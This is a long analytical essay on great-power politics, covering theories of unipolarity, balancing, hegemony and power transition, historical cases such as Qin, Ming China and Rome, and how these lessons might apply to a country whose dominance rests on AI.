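Monteiro's theory fits 2025 better than Wohlforth's. As Monteiro had expected, a great power fought a weak state, two nuclear-armed powers fought each other, and weaker states fought both nuclear powers and one another. Both he and Wohlforth would have predicted that the United States would not fight Russia or China, and it did not.

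### Could the long peace be luck?

The absence of a world war since 1945, which historians call the long peace, may need less explanation than it seems to. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested this with the same list of wars that Monteiro used. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), his follow-up to the original study, describes 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. A new one began every 1.91 years on average. The smallest killed 1,000 people in battle, and the largest, the Second World War, killed more than 16 million.

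When a few wars are thousands of times larger than the rest, long gaps between the largest ones happen by chance. Two of the 95 wars were world wars, or about one every 90 years. If world wars began at random at that rate, the chance of going 80 years without one would be about 41%. Eighty years without a world war is therefore weak evidence that the danger has fallen.

Clauset used a more careful method in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018). He fitted statistical models to the sizes of all the wars and the gaps between them, assuming that the underlying pattern had never changed, and found that the years after 1945 did not look out of place. The peace since then would have to last about another century before anyone could confidently call it a change. He concludes that it may be "substantially more fragile than proponents believe".

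This does not prove that the danger is unchanged, because a test with so few large wars would miss even a big recent improvement. Clauset also measured wars per year, but the number of states that could fight one has grown several times since the nineteenth century. If the rate per year stayed the same, the rate per pair of states must have fallen.

But the result should make us cautious about crediting the peace to any one country. Clauset accepts that people's choices matter for particular wars, but thinks the changing international system limits how much any individual or coalition can alter the long-run pattern (quoted in University of Colorado Boulder, 2018). His data also end in 2003, so they cover only the first part of the unipolar period.

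### Nuclear weapons, democracy and trade

If the danger of great-power war has fallen, unipolarity is only one possible reason. *Unipolarity, status competition, and great power war* (2012), a later version of Wohlforth's argument about status, notes that most other scholars instead credit nuclear deterrence, the spread of democracy, the declining benefits of conquest and changes in ideas. All of these were present after 1991, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of American power. Jervis, in *Unipolarity* (2012), wrote that scholars had neither a strong theory of how unipolar systems work nor much evidence about them.

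Great powers can stay at peace for decades without a single leader, although unipolarity may make such a peace more likely. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided direct war for more than forty years as rivals, and five great powers kept the peace among themselves for nearly forty years under the Concert of Europe.

Nuclear weapons best explain the timing of peace between great powers. Chinese and American armies fought each other in Korea from 1950, when China had no bomb, and have not fought each other since China got one. But nuclear weapons do not prevent smaller wars. India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil region of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested bombs, and again in 2025. Beckley cites a view among Chinese leaders that nuclear deterrence may even make a limited conventional war safer to fight.

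Democracy explains less of the peace. Democracies have very rarely fought each other, which helps explain the peace among the United States, Western Europe and Japan, but not Washington's peace with Moscow or Beijing. Monteiro notes that the United States was at war unusually often after 1990, even though it was a democracy and the world had more democracies than ever before.

The psychologist Steven Pinker and others argue that trade has made a major war too expensive, as Pacific Standard's *War May Be Closer Than We Think* reports. Trade may well make the United States and China more careful. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite trading heavily, and the United States and the Soviet Union did not fight each other during the Cold War even though they traded very little.

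Nuclear deterrence is therefore the most convincing of these explanations, since it covers the years both before and after 1991. But it can fail, as it nearly did over Cuba in 1962, and a single great power might do the most good by making such a failure less likely. If a nuclear war would kill 200 million people, lowering its annual probability by 0.1 percentage points would save an average of 200,000 lives a year, almost as many as organized violence took in 2025. We could not detect such a change by counting past wars. We also could not detect an increase in the risk, which is possible if Monteiro is right that American dominance gives countries like North Korea more reason to build the bomb.

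## Do other states unite against a dominant power?

Wohlforth and Monteiro both assumed that other states would not combine against the United States. For most of the twentieth century, scholars of international relations expected the opposite. According to balance-of-power theory, when one state threatens to dominate the rest, the others arm themselves or form alliances until they can stop it.

The best-known version of the argument that states balance against a dominant power comes from Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz reasoned that since no government protects states from one another, each has to fear any state that grows too strong. A weaker state can build up its own forces and copy the leader's methods, which Waltz called internal balancing, or find allies, which he called external balancing. In 2000 he still described a world with one great power as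 "unnatural". Christopher Layne, another political scientist, had predicted in 1993 that new great powers would end the American lead between 2000 and 2010. Waltz, more cautiously, thought the theory could predict that a new balance would form but not when, which makes it very hard to refute.

European history fits the theory fairly well. Coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and, twice, Germany. But scholars developed the theory from European history, so these cases cannot show that it holds elsewhere.

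### Evidence from outside Europe

*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examines eight cases covering more than 2,000 years. A companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), has a chapter on each case. The cases include Assyria, the Greek cities that faced Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before 221 BC, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

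The researchers tested whether power is normally divided among two or more leading states, and whether states respond to a potential hegemon by arming, allying and copying its methods. They tested these claims separately because such a response, known as balancing, can fail. They counted an alliance as balancing only if it aimed to stop the state that might dominate the whole system. A king who sides with that state to defeat a local enemy is bandwagoning, the opposite of balancing.

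Wohlforth and colleagues found that one state came to dominate in case after case, and concluded that this contradicts any theory in which systems of states tend toward balance. States sometimes balanced against the rising power, but usually too little or too late.

*What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (Oxford University Press, 2019) describes the book as covering more than forty systems of states over 7,500 years. Balanced and unbalanced systems were about equally common, but most systems moved toward dominance by one state over time. Europe was an exception because no state there achieved dominance. The book also has a table of how many decades various systems spent under each distribution of power.

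An even split counts against Waltz's view that balance is the rule, but it doesn't show that dominance is the rule. Counting by decades also gives long-lived empires a lot of weight. An empire that lasts three centuries adds thirty decades to the total, though it may have won its position only once. The count also depends on where we draw a system's borders. Kaufman and colleagues treat Rome as having dominated its system even though Parthia, a large empire to its east, stayed independent. If we include Parthia, Rome looks more like one of two great powers.

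Still, the evidence seems strong enough to reject Waltz's general claim. The political scientist Daniel Nexon reached the same conclusion after reviewing four books in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009). He thought a weaker version might survive, in which states face pressure to balance but this need not produce a balance of power.

Olson's argument about public goods explains why states may fail to unite against a conqueror. Stopping a conqueror benefits every state it might have attacked later, including those that did not fight. Suppose five states would each lose 100 if conquered, and each thinks it has a 20% chance of being conquered. If all five fight now, each loses 15 but escapes an expected loss of 20, so each is 5 better off. But if four could remove most of the danger, leaving the fifth with a 2% risk, the fifth would do better to stay out, since it would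 lose only 2 on average instead of 15. Each of the five can reason this way. Once two have fallen, the other three will be much more willing to fight, but they may be too few to win.

The historian Ludwig Dehio pointed out that large states at Europe's edges, especially Russia and later the United States, kept entering European wars on the side of the weaker coalition. In a system with no such outsiders, states that fail to cooperate against a dominant power have no outside help.

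### How Qin conquered its rivals

Like early modern Europe, ancient China had several independent states that exchanged envoys, made alliances and fought often. For about three centuries after 656 BC, they defeated or outlasted every state that tried to dominate them. Then one of them, Qin, conquered all the others. Hui explains how in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*.

Qin was a weak state in the far west that had lost valuable land to its neighbor Wei. From 356 BC it copied and extended reforms that other states had tried. It replaced nobles with officials chosen for ability, and its administration reached individual households. It gave land to every registered man, then taxed and conscripted him. It rewarded victorious soldiers with land and honors, and might torture or kill deserters.

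Before the reforms, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars that involved a great power. Afterwards it started 51 of 95, and won 47 of those 51. The other states allied against it only eight times, and Qin defeated or broke up five of those alliances.

The coalitions failed partly because Qin's rivals were also trying to expand. Twenty-seven of the 95 wars involved fighting among the six other main states, and Qin often attacked while they were fighting each other. Some of this fighting was reasonable at the time, because until about 288 BC the eastern state of Qi was at least as strong as Qin, so Qin's neighbors had more than one possible conqueror to worry about. In 284 BC an alliance crushed Qi, which removed the state best able to resist Qin.

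Qin also worked to divide its enemies. In 312 BC it offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about 0.3 miles) to abandon his alliance with Qi. The king broke the alliance, but Qin handed over only six *li*. In 247 BC an allied army under a general from Wei pushed Qin back to the Yellow River. Qin bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumor that the general wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him, and the last alliance to have any success against Qin dissolved.

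By then Qin held about half the territory in the system. Between 230 and 221 BC it conquered the remaining states one at a time, and its king took the title of First Emperor.

Hui argues that European rulers failed to dominate Europe as Qin dominated China because they paid for wars in ways that weakened them. The kings of France and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries, borrowed at ruinous interest rates and sold public offices, so they could seldom defeat an enemy decisively or profit from their conquests. Revolutionary France introduced conscription and better taxation, and Napoleon came close to dominating the continent. But France changed so suddenly that it alarmed other states, while Qin could pretend for decades that it only wanted to regain its former position.

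This argument is persuasive about mercenaries but less so about debt. Eighteenth-century Britain borrowed heavily, and the loans helped it beat France. It is hard to know which methods will weaken a state until one side has lost.

Rome's rivals made mistakes like those Qin's rivals made. In about 200 BC, Rhodes and Pergamon, two of the smaller Greek powers, asked Rome to protect them from King Philip V of Macedon, who was closer and seemed more dangerous. Antiochus III, who ruled much of the Middle East, did little to help Philip when Rome defeated him in 197 BC. Philip then helped the Roman army march against Antiochus. Rome could also replace lost soldiers more easily than any of these rivals, because its Italian allies had to supply troops.

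### The Chinese-led order in East Asia

Qin's empire collapsed within 15 years, but the Han dynasty rebuilt it, and later dynasties reunited China whenever it broke apart. Despite China's enormous size, its neighbors mostly did not unite against it. David Kang, who wrote the East Asian chapter of the companion book, argues that they accepted its leadership and that the result was remarkably peaceful. By his count, China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan fought only two wars with one another from 1368, when the Ming dynasty began, to 1841: China's invasion of Vietnam in 1407 and Japan's invasion of Korea in 1592.

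In this order, Korean and Vietnamese kings sent missions to the Chinese court with tribute and acknowledged the emperor as their superior. He confirmed new kings in office, sent gifts in return and allowed the missions to trade. The kings otherwise governed their own countries. This is hegemony in the sense used here, though a fairly light form of it.

The two wars show some of what held the order together. Vietnamese rebels drove out the Chinese army in 1427, and their leader, Le Loi, then sought the emperor's recognition and resumed the tribute. Chinese approval was apparently valuable even to a leader who had just defeated China. When Japan invaded Korea, hoping to go on and conquer China, the Ming sent armies to help the Koreans, partly to protect China itself, as Olson would expect.

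Four countries make only six pairs that could go to war, while ten make 45, so we should expect more wars in Europe. But the number of pairs does not explain the whole difference. Two wars among six pairs in 473 years is about one war per pair every 1,400 years. At that rate, ten European states would have started a war about once every 32 years, but they fought far more often.

The choice of countries matters more, because Kang's count leaves out China's wars with the peoples of the northern grasslands, who did not accept Chinese ideas about rank. Mongols captured a Ming emperor in 1449. The Manchus invaded Korea twice and then conquered China itself in the seventeenth century. In the 1750s their Qing dynasty destroyed the Dzungars, a Mongol people of perhaps 600,000, most of whom died or fled. The count also excludes the army that the Qing sent into Vietnam in 1788, during a civil war there.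 While at peace with China, Vietnam conquered most of its southern neighbor Champa.

China's neighbors may also have been too weak to resist, and Japan too far across the water to be worth conquering. Hui doubts that China was naturally peaceful, citing research that found a warlike strategic tradition there. Kang's evidence is still useful, because weakness alone would not explain why China so seldom tried to conquer Korea. Oxford University Press says the order lasted because of shared ceremonies and Chinese rulers who mostly showed restraint. The order worked best for countries that already shared China's writing and Confucian learning, and it gave people outside that culture very little protection.

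### Resistance without alliances

No military alliance formed against the United States in the 1990s, which was a problem for Waltz and Layne's argument. Some scholars answered that states were resisting in quieter ways. The political scientists Robert Pape and T. V. Paul called this "soft balancing", which means using diplomacy, international institutions, trade or the refusal of bases to make a strong state's policies harder to carry out, without threatening force. *Restraining Great Powers* (2020), a review of Paul's book of that name, gives Paul's reasons why states would choose these methods: the United States was too strong to confront, institutions were robust, and international norms discouraged military expansion.

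Their main example was the opposition to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Turkey refused to admit American troops, and France, Germany and Russia resisted the invasion at the Security Council.

Critics thought "soft balancing" was a new name for ordinary disagreement. Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander wrote that it was "identical to traditional diplomatic friction". Brooks and Wohlforth argued that governments opposed the war for other reasons, such as their voters' dislike of it. If France would have opposed the same war by a weaker country, then American power was not the reason for its opposition. France probably would have objected to some such wars, so the critics seem right about most of the examples, though a government can object to a war and also want to limit American power.

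According to Stuenkel (2015), Brooks and Wohlforth claimed in *World Out of Balance* (2008) that once a state's lead passes a certain threshold, the usual constraints on its security policy largely stop working.

Another explanation is that states respond to threats and not to power alone. Walt argued in the 1980s that a strong state worries others more when it is close, well armed for attack and apparently hostile. The United States is an ocean away from most of the countries that might oppose it. Jack Levy and William Thompson studied five centuries of European alliances and found that great powers tended to unite against the strongest army on the continent but not against the strongest navy. A navy can ruin a country's trade but can't march on its capital, which would also explain why Europe never formed a grand coalition against Victorian Britain.

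### Has China's rise ended unipolarity?

The end of unipolarity would support Waltz's theory only if other states had brought it about by balancing. China has gained power mainly by becoming richer, which it would have wanted to do in any case. But it has also spent much of the money on missiles, ships and nuclear weapons that could keep American forces away from its coast. In *Realism and the Great Balance of Power Debate*, Nexon thinks both Russia and China have balanced to some degree, and warns against expecting every case to look like the naval race between Britain and Germany.

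Brooks and Wohlforth still consider the world unipolar, but they now call the system "partial unipolarity" because the American lead has shrunk since the 1990s. The Stockholm institute estimates that the United States accounted for about 37% of the world's military spending in 2024 and China for about 12%. Shifrinson (2023), in *The Long Unipolar Moment?*, objects that great powers have seldom been equals. The Soviet Union never matched American technology, yet everybody considered it a great power. Shifrinson counts a state as a great power if it can influence the other leading states in peacetime and fight them respectably in war.

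Brooks and Wohlforth reply that Ukraine, Iran and North Korea would qualify as great powers by that standard, and that the Cold War would have had far more than two. The standard is too loose, but the Soviet example still weakens their case, because China's economy was about 70% as large as America's in 2023, a higher share than the Soviet economy ever reached.

More recent writers mostly describe the American position as weakening. Chase-Dunn and Zhai (2025), in *U.S. Hegemony In Evolutionary Perspective*, compare the American trajectory with those of earlier hegemonies. IERI's *Hegemony, Multipolarity and International Systems*, an opinion paper of July 2026, lists American decline and China's rise among the forces changing the system, but mostly asserts this rather than measuring it. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* counts three great powers, including Russia, whose economy is much smaller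 than those of the other two. In an ISSF roundtable, the political scientist Rosemary Kelanic criticized Brooks and Wohlforth for relying too much on past trends to forecast Chinese power and neglecting the chance of a sudden break from those trends.

The alliances support Waltz less than the spending does. Russia and China cooperate closely but have no treaty that obliges either to fight for the other. Japan, Australia and the Philippines have drawn closer to the United States as China has grown, because China is the nearer danger. Even the allies that Trump threatened with tariffs in 2025 and 2026 looked for new customers but stayed allied with the United States. So far, serious balancing against American power has come mainly from Russia and China, which already had reasons to fear it.

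### When a rival catches up

Power transition theory draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Waltz's about which distribution of power is safe. A. F. K. Organski, who proposed it in 1958, thought peace was most secure when one satisfied state was far stronger than the rest. War becomes likely when a dissatisfied state has nearly caught up, since the challenger can now hope to win and the leader can no longer be sure of winning. A commitment problem may also make the leader prefer to fight early. The rising state may promise to respect the leader's interests, but the leader knows that the promise will be harder to enforce every year.

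In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler tested this on the strongest states since 1860. They found that contenders for first place fought each other only when one was overtaking the other, and then in about half the cases. But their list had only five such wars, and they counted different pairs of enemies in the same world war separately. The two world wars also had much in common, including Germany's part in both, so they are not really independent tests.

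Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) lists 16 occasions in 500 years when a rising power challenged a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. That share depends on which rivalries are included, and it may be too high because historians notice the rivalries that led to wars and may overlook the ones that came to nothing.

The best-known peaceful transition is from Britain to the United States. In 1895 President Cleveland demanded that Britain submit a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana to arbitration, and hinted at war if it refused. Britain agreed. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to a share in any canal across Central America, and over the next few years it withdrew most of its warships from the Caribbean. Canada would have been very hard to defend, and Britain needed its ships nearer home to face Germany.

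Organski's followers say the United States overtook Britain without a war because it was satisfied with the order Britain had made. But an American president had hinted at war with Britain over a South American border, which suggests that the country was not especially satisfied. If we decide that a challenger was satisfied because it did not fight, no evidence could disprove the theory. Germany was catching up with Britain in the same years, and the two countries traded and had related royal families, yet they went to war. The main difference seems to be that Britain could safely give the United States what it wanted by leaving the Caribbean, while letting Germany control the sea around Britain would have endangered it.

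The theory explains little about dominant states that fall in other ways. The Manchus conquered China although they had a small fraction of its population and never came close to equaling it. They got through the Great Wall in 1644 because rebels had already taken Beijing and a Ming general let them in.

### Assyria, Qin and the Mongols

Writers who discuss the benefits of dominance usually choose Rome, Britain and the United States as examples. All three lasted long enough to have admirers and left records in languages that Western scholars read. If we choose examples because they turned out fairly well, dominance will seem to turn out fairly well even if it usually doesn't.

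Other states united against Assyria, which dominated the Middle East in the eighth and seventh centuries BC, but not in time to prevent most of its conquests. Assyrian kings boasted in inscriptions of flaying rebels alive, and one modern estimate based on these inscriptions is that they deported about 4.5 million people over three centuries. In 853 BC, a dozen kings joined forces to fight Assyria at Qarqar, in Syria. They held it off for some years, but their alliance broke up. The Babylonians and Medes finally destroyed the Assyrian capital in 612 BC, about a century after most of the conquests and after a civil war had weakened Assyria.

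The Mongols conquered most of the land from Korea to Hungary in the thirteenth century. Estimates of the death toll reach 30 or 40 million, but they rely on censuses that may have missed people who had fled. The Song dynasty in southern China helped the Mongols destroy its northern enemy, the Jin, in 1234, and the Mongols then conquered the Song. The Mongols stayed united only until about 1260, when the ruling family began fighting over the succession.

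These cases barely change the conclusion about public goods. The Mongols protected merchants across Asia and ran a horse relay for messengers, Qin standardized China's coins, weights and writing, and Assyria built roads. Like Olson's "stationary bandit", even very cruel rulers gained from supplying public goods. But these cases make the record on abuse of the weak far worse, and they show that we can infer almost nothing from safe roads about how a dominant power treats people. They also worsen the record on durability, since Qin's empire and the united Mongol empire both fell apart within a lifetime.

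A defender of hegemonic stability theory could object that Assyria, Qin and the Mongols were conquerors, not hegemons leading independent states. That is mostly true, but the same objection rules out Rome, leaving only Britain and the United States, the two cases the theory's founders built it from. Ming and Qing China could replace Rome, though their record is mixed. Their relations with Korea fit the theory fairly well, but the Qing conquest of the Dzungars fits it badly.

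A fairer method would apply the same four tests to every state that the companion book's table counts as the only great power of its time. Nobody seems to have done this, and the evidence would be very uneven. For example, most of what we know about Assyria's victims comes from Assyrian sources.

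## Which lessons carry over to dominance secured by AI?

A country that led the world in AI would probably share some of the conditions that shaped what happened under earlier dominant powers, though it would have little in common with Assyria and only slightly more with Victorian Britain. Like those powers, it would gain from benefits that everyone enjoys, its rivals would anticipate its rise, and no court could hold it to its promises.

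### Would the leader pay for everyone's safety?

If a careless company or government lost control of a superintelligence, people could die in every country, even those with no AI industry. Preventing this is close to a pure public good, and Olson's reasoning suggests that a large state should be willing to pay for it alone.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an AI disaster that kills everyone, and a safety program would lower that chance to 0.99%. The United States has about 340 million people, so the program would save an average of 34,000 American lives a year. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. Although Americans are only about 4% of the people it protects, the program would therefore be worth at least $340 billion a year to the United States, far more than any government spends on AI safety.

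A leading state might not slow down for safety, because many officials doubt the danger and because slowing down would give up part of its lead. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. They consider Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, so they will build it. Everyone else bears the 10% risk too, and many of them would rather live under Chinese dominance than die.

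The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that public goods differ in whose effort counts. AI safety has features of both a vaccine, which only the best laboratory has to develop, and a dike around an island, which protects everyone only as well as its lowest section.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI, so each has reason to share its methods of control freely. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks that hinder unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The precedent is encouraging, but those locks did not make the weapons more powerful. A method that makes AI reliably obey its developers also makes it more useful, including to an army, so a leading state may hesitate to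 share it.

Keeping everyone from building a dangerous system is more like maintaining the dike. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working toward human-level AI, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Even a leader that took every precaution would be at risk from the least careful of the other projects. It would have to restrain those projects, so the coercive strand of hegemonic stability theory applies.

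In that strand of the theory, a hegemon that kept everyone alive could demand nearly everything other states have in return. It could not enforce this demand by threatening to withdraw protection, because its own people would die too. It would have to use force or withhold benefits that it can deny to particular countries, such as medicines, chips and access to its best AI models.

A more likely abuse is for the leader to define safety in its own favor. It could forbid anyone else to train models above a size that only its own companies have reached. Such a rule might also be a sensible precaution, so outsiders would find it hard to judge the motive. They could at least ask whether the rule binds the leader's own projects and whether foreigners may inspect them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would do poorly by this standard, because it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons.

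In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, a proposal with the same weakness. The cartel would enforce standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Companies would join because members could charge governments more and outsiders might lose access to rich markets. These benefits give companies a private reason to help provide a public good, but they also give members a reason to write standards that their competitors cannot meet.

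### Would rivals strike first?

The case for racing depends on the assumption that superintelligence would let its owner overpower every other state, including those with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman point out that rivals can make the same assumption. A government that expects to lose its independence if another country's project succeeds has a strong motive to bomb or sabotage that project first, even at some risk of nuclear war.

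They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger, and each undermines the case for racing:

- China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would not need to hurry.
- The United States might hide its project, but the data centers would be enormous and too many people would know.
- China might think it could still win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no spare time for safety work.

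Spying makes matters worse. If China can steal the results, the American lead disappears, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

The third condition is looser than Katzke and Futerman suggest. China might hold back because it expects to catch up a few years later, or because it doubts that the winner would destroy it. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller of RAND suggests that Chinese leaders might be content for Americans to develop the technology first, expecting to copy it and put it to better use. They would then want to spy on American laboratories, and bombing them would be counterproductive.

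Rendall and colleagues give other reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late in the race. Cyberattacks might not stop a large AI program, and it is hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would be especially likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. The race also makes Taiwan more important, because the island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

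The doubters have some historical support. The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s, and Soviet officials sounded out American officials about a Soviet attack on them in 1969, but neither country attacked. Governments that have bombed nuclear facilities, such as Israel in Iraq in 1981 and the United States in Iran in 2025, chose countries that had no nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which players who had fallen behind in AI regularly went to war, but this is weak evidence because the players were not risking their own cities.

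The political scientist James Fearon, also writing in the collection, thinks AI will not give anyone a reason to strike. To escape nuclear retaliation, the leader would need either a nearly perfect defense or an attack that destroyed almost every enemy weapon at once. Nobody could test such an attack beforehand, and the defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide bombs near the attacker's ports.

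China has roughly 600 nuclear warheads. If an attack had a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, about six would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all of them would be about 0.2%. Even at 99.9% per warhead, the attacker would have only a 55% chance of destroying them all. A cyberattack on the command system might disable many weapons together, which could improve the attacker's odds, but Fearon expects the effect to be temporary.

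If Fearon is right, China has little reason to attack an American AI project, but the United States also has little prospect of dominating China. Someone who believes AI could give a country a decisive strategic advantage therefore cannot use his argument to show that pursuing one would be safe.

Mueller adds that leaders may believe exaggerated claims about AI and act on them. He therefore advises a country that is ahead in AI not to oversell what the technology can do for its military. That advice is hard to follow when companies attract investors by making big promises about AI. He also thinks small attacks are harder to deter than large ones. A missile strike would reveal who launched it, but a government might hope to hide its role in a cyberattack, damage to a power line or the murder of a researcher, and any of these could start a larger war.

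Defending against attack can conflict with reassuring rivals. The more a country hardens its data centers, the less sure its rivals can be that they could stop it from misusing its AI. Mueller favors measures that protect without threatening anyone, such as spreading facilities out and getting better at tracing attacks.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China are in a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, both countries get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual way, their table gives the 2 to the country that holds back, but their argument requires the reverse.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that the other will too, so even quite unreliable inspections could give it enough confidence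 to do so.

This result depends heavily on how much a country gains by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a country would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back before holding back itself. If it were worth more than 10, each would race whatever the other did, and inspections would help only if cheaters were punished. Aschenbrenner in effect puts the value above 10, because he expects the United States to keep control of its systems and to use its victory well.

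### Why would anyone believe a promise of restraint?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They are concerned with American security, since a rival that believes the promise has less reason to attack. They describe two problems that make this commitment harder than an ordinary one.

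In the "power shift" problem, a country's promise has to bind it even after it becomes much stronger. The prospect of losing trade or allies might deter the United States from breaking a promise today but matter little once AI had made it far richer and stronger. Ikenberry's theory of strategic restraint had an easier case to explain, because the United States in 1945 expected its lead to shrink.

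In the "type shift" problem, the country's intentions change, either because voters elect a different president or because the same officials become more ambitious once dominance is within reach. Flamininus may have been sincere when he promised the Greeks their freedom in 196 BC, but he was long dead when Rome destroyed Corinth.

A state can try to prove its intentions with a costly signal, an action that a state with worse intentions would lose too much by imitating. Patell and Guest analyze four kinds.

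| Signal | When the state pays | Can it avoid or recover the cost by behaving well? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Money spent on making AI follow published rules |
| Installment cost | Later | No | The yearly cost of continuing that work |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes | Assets that a third party holds and later returns |

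Sunk costs and installment costs cannot show a rival that a government is restrained in this case. Suppose an aggressive government values dominance at 100, a restrained one values it at zero, and a preventive war would leave either of them worse off by 30. The restrained government would accept costs of up to 30 to avoid the war, while the aggressive one would accept up to 130, because avoiding the war also lets it go on to dominate. The aggressive government can therefore match any cost the restrained one would accept, so the rival cannot tell which kind it faces.

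Tying hands and reducible costs can work, because the state loses something only if it breaks its word. But the loss has to be at least as large as the gain from dominance, which is 100 in this example. The loss of reputation would probably be smaller than that. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and other countries would have little power to punish a state that already dominated them.

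The United States might make a larger deposit by keeping many of its AI chips in another country and using them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. Patell and Guest argue that nobody knows how large the deposit should be, and that AI could make today's fortune look trivial. They add that a dominant country might take its property back by force, though it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

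Another approach is to make abuse impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. American AI systems would be unable to design decisive weapons, or would refuse to, even if officials ordered it. Developers cannot yet make refusals reliable. Rivals would also need proof that no secret system existed, and an approved system might help build a successor without the restriction. Even a system that did only general science might invent something an army could use. Inspectors would have to establish what a computer program would never do, rather than find mines and factories as the Baruch Plan would have required.

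Patell and Guest also propose more modest steps, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave, and giving Congress more say over a first strike. The wording of such a law would matter a great deal. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities" under the law that limits presidents to 60 days of fighting without approval. A 2014 bill to strengthen Congress's role covered combat by "members of the armed forces" lasting more than a week, so it might not cover an attack by AI, which could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Some signals could backfire. For example, new rules for weapons designed by AI might suggest that the United States expected to have them soon.

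Patell and Guest are most optimistic about cases where the rival is unsure what will happen. In their model, a rival compares the harm of war now with the risk of subjugation later. If war would do it 20 units of harm and subjugation 100, it attacks when it thinks the chance of subjugation is above 20%.

Suppose China is certain that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage. China would then hold back only if American reassurances brought its estimate of the chance of American ill will below 20%. Now suppose China sees only a 50% chance that AI can confer such an advantage, and a 60% chance that the United States would get it first. The combined chance is 30%, so China would hold back as long as it put the chance of American ill will below about 67%, which is a much easier target for diplomats.

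The model also assumes that an attack always stops the project. If attacks worked only half the time, China would attack only if it thought the overall chance of subjugation was above 40%, because it might fight a war and still be subjugated.

Patell and Guest's finding seems right, but supporters of a large American lead can take less comfort from it. The more clearly the United States was winning, the less doubt its rivals would have, so they would be harder to reassure just when they were most afraid. Doubt can also be dangerous. In her collection with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of ambiguity is the main threat to stability, because governments may misjudge one another. She thinks faster and more open progress might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replies in effect that speed makes companies and countries cut corners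 on safety.

### Would the winner become a hegemon?

Aschenbrenner calls his position "AGI realism", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Critics of this position draw on theories of hegemony to argue that winning an AI race would bring a military lead, whereas a hegemon also needs economic influence, institutions that others accept and allies who expect to benefit. If the race had already driven away allies and cut trade with rivals, the winner might have only force left. Force often achieves less than expected, as in Afghanistan, where the Taliban returned to power in 2021 although the American economy was more than a thousand times as large as the Afghan economy.

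The critics also point to the 1990s, when the American lead was greatest. The United States withdrew from Somalia in 1994, could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998, and stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change while other countries went ahead. These examples are accurate but selective. In the same decade the United States helped persuade Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory, and the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to make it permanent. But Russia supported both efforts, so they are further evidence of what a small group of states can achieve.

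Some of the critics' other historical claims are less reliable. They cite power transition theory to show that hegemony provokes resistance, but that claim comes from balance-of-power theory, which has a poor record outside Europe. They also claim that no hegemon since 1688 has emerged without conflict. This is true of 1991 only if the proxy wars of the Cold War count as conflict, since the Soviet Union broke up without fighting the United States.

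Their argument about timing is stronger. If AI improves steadily, there may be no clear line between superintelligence and the systems just below it. A rival a year behind might still have AI good enough to protect itself or to cause a catastrophe. The leader would then have to decide whether to use force while its advantage was uncertain and probably temporary.

The best reply to the critics is that an AI leader would need to control much less than they assume. It would have to stop others from training the most dangerous systems, but it would not have to govern Afghanistan or set climate policy. Training those systems currently requires huge data centers and chips that only a few companies can make. The leader would also care far more about preventing this training than the United States ever cared about Somalia, and AI might make it rich enough to win back allies.

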